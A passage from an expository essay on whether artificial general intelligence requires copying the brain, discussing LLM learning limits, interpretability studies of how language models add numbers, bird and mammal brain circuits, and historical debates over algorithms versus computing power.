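A brain emulation with fixed synapses could not learn a trade, and an LLM's weights are normally fixed too. A company can train the model further, but this can damage its existing abilities, and companies rarely do it for a single user's job. An LLM instead adapts to new information in its context window, the text it can process at one time. When the conversation ends, the LLM loses what it learned there unless a program has saved it.

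Engineers have found ways around this. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier ones. Sublime (2024) argued in *The AI Race* that neural networks were a poor basis for AGI. One of his criteria was remembering earlier tasks well enough to avoid repeating mistakes, and good notes may meet it. A note can record why a repair failed or what a customer dislikes, but it is less useful for skills that people learn by practice and can't put into words, such as an editor's sense that a paragraph is in the wrong place.

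How well an AI system plays unfamiliar games can depend heavily on what it retains between steps. In ARC-AGI-3, the system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% when it could keep only notes it had chosen to write. With the same weights, it scored up to 99.9% when the program running it also preserved its internal reasoning from one step to the next.

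### Learning from few examples

The ARC-AGI-3 result also weakens the common complaint that AI systems need far more examples than people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It described each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used those rules to plan.

The complaint still applies to how the model got its weights, since it learned from more text than anyone could read before it saw any of these games. The games are also small and turn-based, so a few rules can describe everything that happens in them. Yann LeCun, who developed early convolutional networks, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Driving conditions can't be described by a short list of rules, and a learner has to react while traffic is moving. People also start with a brain shaped by evolution and years of seeing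 and moving, so the 20 hours also leave out much of their preparation.

### Judging what is worth doing

Chandra and colleagues found that agents were much better at calculating than at deciding what to calculate. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and in their experience agents are bad at this. When asked for new problems, agents dwelt on details that people would find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify these impressions, but METR's June evaluation was consistent with them. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

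Training probably explains part of this gap between calculation and judgement. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so a model can practise on millions of problems. Nobody has a program that checks whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, and finding out may take years. In September METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

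### The dispute over whether this is general intelligence

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, write that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another. Nobody asks for a definitive test of a colleague's general intelligence or denies it to someone who cannot do physics. In Johnson's account for the University of California, they instead look for increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The first level is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, as in Turing's test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is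 revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They argue that LLMs have already reached the first two levels and that general intelligence does not require the third. They accuse critics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026).

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* came out in February, and mathematical results in the following months have strengthened its case on performance. It acknowledges that many researchers disagree, citing a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, that question was about larger versions of early-2025 methods, and the survey predates all the results described above.

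Richard Sutton, who helped to develop temporal-difference learning, has a more specific objection. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He said it therefore has no proper goal, and that the results of its actions cannot correct it because it does not learn while it works. He wanted agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, as animals do, and said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. When Patel brought up success in mathematics, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. By that reasoning, even the Riemann proof would not answer his objection. Agents that work out the rules of unfamiliar games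 are harder to reconcile with his view, although they lose what they learn unless something saves it.

LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of actions. He wants to train networks to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next in a video, since predicting every pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company based on this idea. He also argues that a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years as a large LLM gets from all its training text. The child is awake for about 16,000 hours in that time, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. But blind children become generally intelligent without this data, so vision can't be essential.

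Another of LeCun's arguments has aged badly. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

AI agents now produce correct work far longer than 10,000 tokens. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a permanent error, an answer of that length would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. But errors need not be permanent, because a model that checks its work, or reads an error message from the proof assistant Lean, can go back and correct them.

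LeCun also rejects the term AGI. In December 2025 he said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Chen and colleagues set that view aside by assuming that people have general intelligence, and anyone who asks how to build an AGI also sets it aside.

An AGI has to learn new tasks as well as perform familiar ones. Chen and colleagues have the stronger case on performance, but their critics have the stronger case on learning. A brilliant employee who had to rely on notes for everything learned since being hired would still lack something important. If either critic is right about what LLMs lack, engineers might still be able to supply it without simulating a brain. Sutton proposes programs that learn from reward for as long as they are in use, and LeCun proposes training a different kind of artificial network.

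### Whether LLMs copy brains through human writing

Someone who thinks AGI requires a brain can reply that LLMs rely on human brains indirectly, because people produced all the data in their first stage of training. Human brains worked out the concepts, proofs and habits of argument that an LLM copies. So an LLM's success might show only that imitating brains works, which is close to Byrnes's complaint that LLMs depend on imitation.

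Much of this is true, but it changes what "copying a brain" means. A model trained on text does not emulate the brains of the people who wrote it, even if it simulates those people. People also depend on what others have written. A child who grew up without language or teachers would not rediscover calculus, but mathematicians who learned it from others are not just copying Newton's brain.

Reinforcement learning provides a better reply, because it rewards answers for being right rather than for resembling what a person wrote. Sublime notes that DeepMind trained its first champion Go program, AlphaGo, on 30 million moves from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. DeepMind could not do the same with the computer game StarCraft II, which has far more possible actions. It first had to train its program AlphaStar on 65,000 human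 games, because random play would almost never have found a sensible strategy.

LLMs are much more like AlphaStar. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. But the model began as a network that had already learned to predict human text. A network with random weights would have written gibberish and never received a reward.

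It is also unclear how much of the improvement was new ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this kind of training. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more, which suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities reliable. But reliability can determine whether a model completes a long task. A model that gets each step right half the time will almost never finish a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 37% of the time.

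The newest mathematical results go beyond copying in the sense that Claude had no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate, but they may still owe a great deal to human ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can be solved by a new combination of known methods, and that experts may need time to tell such a combination from a new idea. To separate an LLM's own discoveries from the human ideas it learned, researchers could train one only on text from before 1900, let it practise on problems that a computer can check, and see how much of twentieth-century mathematics it finds.

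## Whether the same ability requires the same mechanism

An LLM that learns from human writing could give the same answers as people but work them out differently. A text may state that 36 + 59 is 95 without recording how the writer calculated it. Addition is a good ability to compare because schools teach a standard method for it and researchers have traced how several neural networks do it.

### Adding on a circle

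Researchers started with small networks and modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer trained on examples did this kind of addition. It represented numbers as points on circles and added them by adding their angles.

Suppose the numbers from 0 to 11 sit on a circle, each 30° further round than the one before. The network stores a number at angle x as two coordinates, cos x and sin x. To add a number at angle y, it can use the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry:

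cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The number 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The first formula gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake. Adding a second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the one before, makes this less likely. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on this circle, so 2 and 4 score −0.87 on it and 0 in total. The right answer now scores 2, and the next-highest answers, 1 and 5, score 1. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight circles in the networks they studied.

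*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies from 2022 to 2025 in which networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle, although their designers had not built in that arrangement.

### Addition in language models

LLMs learn from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap round at 12. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three LLMs with 6 to 8 billion parameters as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector for each number lay close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 gives whether it is odd or even. The number 17, for example, is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

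A pattern in a model's vectors might play no part in its calculations, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the LLM GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum, such as 20 + 5, and partway through the calculation replaced its vector for 20 with the helix's version of another number, such as 63. If GPT-J uses the helix, this should shift its answer towards 68. At the layer where the swap worked best, it raised the new answer's score by 7.21 on average. Copying in GPT-J's own vector for the new number raised that score by 8.34, and using a polynomial curve with the same number of terms instead of the helix raised it by only 3.09.

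They also found that GPT-J's attention moves the helices for both numbers to the end of the text, that its middle layers build a helix for the sum, and that later layers turn that helix into an answer. But they could not isolate the multiplication of coordinates that the angle-addition formulas require, so their evidence is much stronger for how GPT-J represents the sum than for how it calculates it.

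Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar study of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path in the network combined "near 36" with "near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The helix could supply the information for both paths, since its line and largest circle give a number's approximate size and its circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

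When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing sums in a single pass. Claude's answer illustrates why Newell and Simon avoided asking people for theories about their own minds.

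The path for last digits was also active outside arithmetic questions, such as when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, again a sum of numbers ending in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" component with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

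Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to count months, in a way that few people would. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Its vectors for the months form a circle, so it could have moved halfway round instead, and a researcher who had looked only at that circle would have guessed the wrong mechanism. Only 28 neurons, all in one layer, do the sum. They also handle days of the week and ordinary addition, and their circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work, suggests that training encourages this kind of reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters.

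### A single algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied which sums activate individual neurons in four LLMs, including GPT-J, and came to a different conclusion. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as both numbers being odd. Each neuron narrows down the answer only a little, but many of them raise the score of 158, so it ends up with the highest score.

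Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the arithmetic done by the LLMs they studied. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule, and concluded that LLMs do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by following a robust algorithm or memorising the answers.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule, but it also detects a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding on circles may be one of several methods a model uses together. This method also seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's answer can be changed by altering only the directions in its vectors that most resemble circles.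 This had 84% of the effect of altering all the relevant directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in the newer Gemma 4 12B.

Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways, and the mistakes of LLMs suggest that they do not carry digits as a pupil would. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model add three ten-digit numbers at a time. A smaller sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates the mechanism they propose. The units add up to 11 and the tens to 14. A pupil carries 1 from the units, gets 15 tens and carries 1 into the hundreds. The model seems to estimate a continuous quantity, 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and round it down to a carry of 1.

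A small error makes no difference if that quantity is 1.51, but if it is 1.02, the error can push it below 1 and make the digit one too low. Wen and colleagues found that the model's mistakes clustered near these thresholds, as their theory predicts. A pupil who forgets to carry has no obvious reason to forget more often at 1.02 than at 1.51.

### Whether two circuits use the same algorithm

Researchers disagree, even for the clock sums, about how many algorithms the networks learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, named the method of adding angles "Clock" and reported that some networks learn another method, "Pizza". A Pizza network averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

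On the 12-hour circle, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their average lies in the direction of 225°. So does the average of 6 and 9, which also add up to 3. The average of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. So if two numbers add up to 3, their average lies on one line through the centre, and each of the other totals has its own line. The network can find the answer by working out which line the average is on. For this it only has to calculate absolute values, which is easier for an ordinary layer of artificial neurons than the multiplication that Clock needs. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their average is at the centre and lies on every line, so the network also needs other circles.

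*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza, which look like different algorithms, are two versions of a single one related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, a number's remainders are sometimes enough to identify it. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

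Each neuron in the networks is active for a group of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is the one that the groups have in common. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, because the groups overlap and have no sharp edges. They prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen circles have at least an even chance of separating the right answer modulo 113 from every wrong one by a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus ten times larger, it takes six circles to have the same chance. In the networks they trained, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

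*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of circuits, treating all the neurons for one circle as a group, and concluded that the designs associated with Clock and Pizza use equivalent representations and the same algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away. One programmer might write it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled code would look quite different. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, as with Bechtel and Mundale's mental states. But at any useful level of detail, finding the overlap of several groups differs from the schoolbook method of addition. A pocket calculator uses yet another procedure, adding in binary with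 logic circuits. Addition can therefore be done by several mechanisms, and machines don't have to copy how people do it.

### Birds and mammals

The networks that have circles in common were also trained by engineers using similar methods, often on the same task. Evolution provides a comparison in which nobody chose the design. Mammals think largely with the neocortex, a mostly six-layered sheet of neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Birds have a pallium too, but most of it appears to consist of clusters of neurons without clear layers, according to *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* (2023).

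Some birds are nevertheless very capable. New Caledonian crows can join short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food. Ravens will choose a tool and keep it for a task they expect to face 17 hours later. A grey parrot named Alex learned to say how many objects were on a tray and whether two of them differed in colour or shape. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that a macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium. A rhesus monkey has about 1.7 billion in its cortex, although its whole brain is several times heavier.

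In both birds and mammals, information from the senses passes through three kinds of neuron. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The second combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Biologists have long argued about whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, or evolved it separately. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question.

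In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how the circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should still grow from the same part of the embryo by a similar programme. To find out when chick neurons form, they injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, then checked where the labelled neurons ended up. They also measured which genes were active in individual cells.

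In the best-known version of the bird circuit, the neurons that form first receive signals from the thalamus. In mice, other kinds of neurons form before the ones that receive these signals. The last neurons to form in mice combine signals, while the last to form in this part of the chick's brain play no role in the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately, and their mathematical model suggests that similar demands shaped the circuits' parts.

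The other two studies compared the cells themselves. Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), compared catalogues of cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles and found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with the other animals, while many excitatory types have diverged. Two parts of the chicken's pallium that start in different places also become more alike in gene activity as they mature, so convergence can happen even within one brain. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control genes in each type of cell. These were very similar across species in inhibitory neurons and in cells that aren't neurons.

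Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison also shows the limits of the evidence. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both evolved from an inherited forelimb. The arrangement of the circuits also evolved separately in birds and mammals, but from inherited parts, including neurons, synapses, the same main chemical signals and the same families of inhibitory cells.

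Crows and parrots use tools, plan and do simple counting without a six-layered neocortex, so these abilities don't require one. But their brains still consist of neurons, as do the brains of octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. None of these animals can therefore show that the abilities are possible without neurons.

The difference in layout may also be smaller than it looks. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the bird pallium run in a grid of layers and columns, rather like those of the cortex. Neurons in crows also represent numbers much as monkeys' neurons do. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder reported in 2015 that each of these crow neurons responds most strongly to a particular number of dots and less strongly to nearby numbers, and that neurons tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range. Byrnes could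 take these similarities as a sign that both brains run much the same learning algorithm. But the studies in *Science* compared cells, genes and development, and did not test how either circuit learns.

### Predicting brain recordings from a language model

Researchers have also compared LLMs with human brains directly. They record the brain activity of people reading or listening to sentences, give the same sentences to an LLM, and take the vector for each sentence from one of its layers. Then they fit a formula of the form

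predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

for each small region of the brain. The x's are the entries in the LLM's vector, and the fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b. The researchers test the formula on sentences they left out of the fitting and calculate r, the correlation between the predicted and recorded activity.

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers therefore estimate a ceiling, usually from how well other people's recordings predict one person's, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the correlation is 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, the model scores 75%.

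Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made this method well known in 2021. They tested 43 language models on three sets of recordings. The best models scored close to 100% on two of the sets, but scores were much lower on the third, in which people listened to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, which suggested that the brain might be predicting words too. However, the ceiling for the largest set was a correlation of only about 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so even a perfect score meant accounting for about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

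Networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, surprisingly still scored well above zero. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024 and 2025. The largest set has 627 sentences, in passages of three or four. Brain signals drift slowly, and the sentences in a passage share a topic. If researchers divide the sentences at random, one sentence of a passage may be in the test data while its neighbours are in the fitting data. When Feghhi and colleagues divided the data this way, a feature that recorded only how close together the sentences had appeared scored higher than the LLMs.

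They then kept whole passages out of the fitting. Sentence length and position in the passage now fully accounted for the untrained networks' scores. Those two features and the meanings of individual words, taken without context, accounted for most of the trained models' scores. An LLM's vectors carry information about all three features, and brain activity varies with them, so a model can score well without processing sentences the way the brain does. The features left a small part of the trained models' scores unexplained, so some of the match may come from how the models combine words.

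In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues used stricter tests to follow language models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose early, as they learned grammar, then levelled off while they kept gaining knowledge and reasoning ability. Larger models did not reliably match better. This suggests that LLMs can become considerably more capable without becoming more like the part of the brain they resemble most. It does not rule out a match with other brain areas, since people think with more than their language areas.

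Other groups now treat predicting brain activity as the goal. In 2025 a team at Meta won a competition to predict brain scans of four people watching films, using features from separate AI models for text, sound and video. On films unlike those in the training data, its model's predictions correlated with the scans at about 0.21 on average. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in training networks on vast amounts of brain data. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether such models will also explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation would have to include the body. The dispute over Centaur raised the same problem. A network trained on brain scans also provides little evidence about whether an LLM trained on text came to resemble a brain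 on its own.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. They reasoned that photographs and captions are both shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should come to represent that world in the same way.

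To test this, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand photographs with captions. For each pair, they found the ten photographs that a vision network represented as most similar to the photograph, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the caption. The score is the average share of pairs that appear in both lists. Language models that were better at their own task scored higher, up to about 0.16. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and identical ones would score 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a weak one with large differences still to explain.

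Numbers fit the hypothesis much better. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight LLMs from three families and found that all of them represent numbers with the same dominant set of waves, but did not find this for other words. Numbers may be an unusually easy case because every text that uses decimal notation follows the same rules, whereas "justice" or "home" appears alongside different words in different texts.

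In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues criticised how researchers measure similarity, arguing that larger networks score higher on common measures simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in how networks arrange items overall disappeared. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text still tended to place the same items close together, which supports a weaker form of the hypothesis.

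Another criticism is that similar representations need not have the same function. Juan and colleagues tested this inside Gemma 4 12B, which takes both text and images. They looked for the directions in its vectors that control the answer to a typed sum, then used them to change its answer to the same kind of sum in a picture. The text directions had only 53% of the effect of the picture's own directions, but 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled them. The model therefore arranges numbers in the same way for text and pictures but stores them in different coordinates. A common measure of similarity would have given the same score whether or not the coordinates matched. This network also learned from text and images together, so it is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than two separate networks would be.

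Llama's handling of months is an even clearer warning, because the model represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Even if a brain scan also revealed a circle of months, it would not show that the brain and Llama arrive at an answer such as February in the same way.

### Which level the evidence shows to be shared

In Marr's terms, two systems with the same ability share the top level, the task, by definition. Their physical parts clearly can differ, since an LLM has no cells, and birds have neurons but lack a mammal's neocortex. Whether two systems share an algorithm is harder to judge, because it depends on how detailed the description is. Clock and Pizza may count as one algorithm if the description is loose enough, but even a loose description doesn't make Claude's parallel estimates the same as carrying the 1. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators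 of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that LLMs differ from human cognition in this respect because they run varied mechanisms in parallel.

When separate systems do use similar mechanisms, the task often explains why. Representing numbers on a circle with period 10 is useful because people write numbers in base ten. Temporal-difference learning resembles the activity of dopamine neurons, and both have to predict delayed rewards. If the task produces the similarity, engineers can get a similar mechanism by training a machine on the task, without scanning a brain.

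Someone who thinks AGI requires copying a brain can reply that addition is too easy a test. Huh and colleagues argue that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Even if there are many good ways to add, there may be only one good way to do everything a person can do, in which case every general intelligence would have to share the brain's algorithm. Nobody has evidence that the range of solutions narrows that far. Even if it does, the argument supports sharing the brain's algorithm, not emulating its neurons, and a network might learn that algorithm through training, as small transformers learned the angle-addition formulas without anyone teaching them trigonometry.

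## Whether the hard part is the algorithm or the hardware

Small transformers learned trigonometry through training, but people first had to design the network, choose a training method and supply enough computing power. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether the main obstacle is algorithms or computing power. Some think computers have been powerful enough for decades and the right algorithm is missing. Others think good algorithms tend to appear once computers are fast enough to run them. The dispute matters for brain emulation because copying a brain would provide a working algorithm that nobody had to invent, but would require a great deal of extra computation.

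### Turing's child machine

Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years, computers would do so well in his test that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions. He thought the problem was "mainly one of programming" and expected engineers to provide good enough hardware.

Turing based this on rough figures. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought the brain used most of its storage for visual memories and very little for higher kinds of thinking. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, or half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 bits. He saw no need for faster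 machines, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, roughly enough to fill the machine, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. An experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and change it. Turing expected this process to resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

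Rewards and punishments would be part of the machine's education, but they carry little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore also need to give the machine instructions in some language. Turing expected that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine.

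This describes fairly well how companies now make LLMs. The training program is short, the network starts with no knowledge, and its makers can't fully explain what it has learned. Turing's figures have held up less well. The 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, at the usual 16 bits each, take up about 10¹² bits, a thousand times his estimate. Much smaller models can hold a conversation, so the minimum may be far lower. He also assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, whereas an LLM is trained on thousands of times more text than any person could read.

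### McCarthy on old computers

In 2007 McCarthy went further than Turing. He thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough to be intelligent, if people had known how to program them. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do at most about 160 million arithmetic operations a second. McCarthy gave no calculation to support his opinion, and he noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas.

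A better method can save more work than any faster computer could. The Logic Theorist found proofs in minutes that an exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to find. But it saved this much on only one narrow kind of problem. For McCarthy to be right, there would have to be a method that saves as much on everything people can do, and nobody had one.

McCarthy expected someone to make a child machine work eventually. He believed the programs of 2007 could not learn much of what a child learns from physical experience, and understood language too poorly to learn much by reading. LLMs have overcome the language obstacle, but with far more computing power than he thought intelligence needed.

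### Moravec's argument from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs tend to improve as fast as their programmers get faster computers. His evidence came partly from his own field. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that the computers in AI and robotics laboratories stayed at about one million instructions per second (MIPS) for years, becoming much cheaper between the 1970s and the mid-1980s but no faster. Their speed began to rise around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances.

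To estimate how much computing power a brain is worth, Moravec started with the retina, which does some processing before it sends signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, says that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

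1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

Moravec was right that the hardware would be ready in the 2020s. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s (operations per second). But the card alone was not enough to produce AGI, so at least one other ingredient was missing. Moravec's supporters can answer that AI did advance very quickly in that decade.

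Progress in robotics could likewise have come from faster hardware or better algorithms. Robots in 1995 had computers a hundred times faster than robots in 1985, but their programmers had also had ten more years to improve their methods. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run old methods on new computers, or new methods with only as much computing power as the old robots had.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

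*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a similar case from the history of AI. It argues that over 70 years, general methods that use computation have been the most effective by a large margin. Sutton thinks the main reason is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers have worked as if the amount of computation available were fixed, in which case building in more human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and general methods can use it.

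Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* cites Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov by massive search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of chess. McCarthy had looked at the same programs and concluded that their programmers lacked such understanding. AlphaZero's later success favours Sutton's view, because AlphaZero learned to play without any human chess knowledge beyond the rules.

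However, Sutton's lesson is compatible with much of what Turing thought. The methods that win in Sutton's account are mainly search and learning, as Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay, and both are algorithms. A computer a million times faster would not have made MYCIN better at medicine, because the program had no way to use the extra speed. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, and that programmers should supply only general methods for discovering that complexity. Turing's child machine would be such a method. Both men wanted people to write a program that learns and let it acquire the knowledge itself, but Turing expected the program to need very little hardware.

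Generality alone isn't enough, either. AIXI could use any amount of computation, but even its bounded version would be far too slow to be useful on any computer people could build. LLMs are often cited as a success of "The Bitter Lesson", but Richard Sutton, who wrote it, thinks they don't learn in the right way.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

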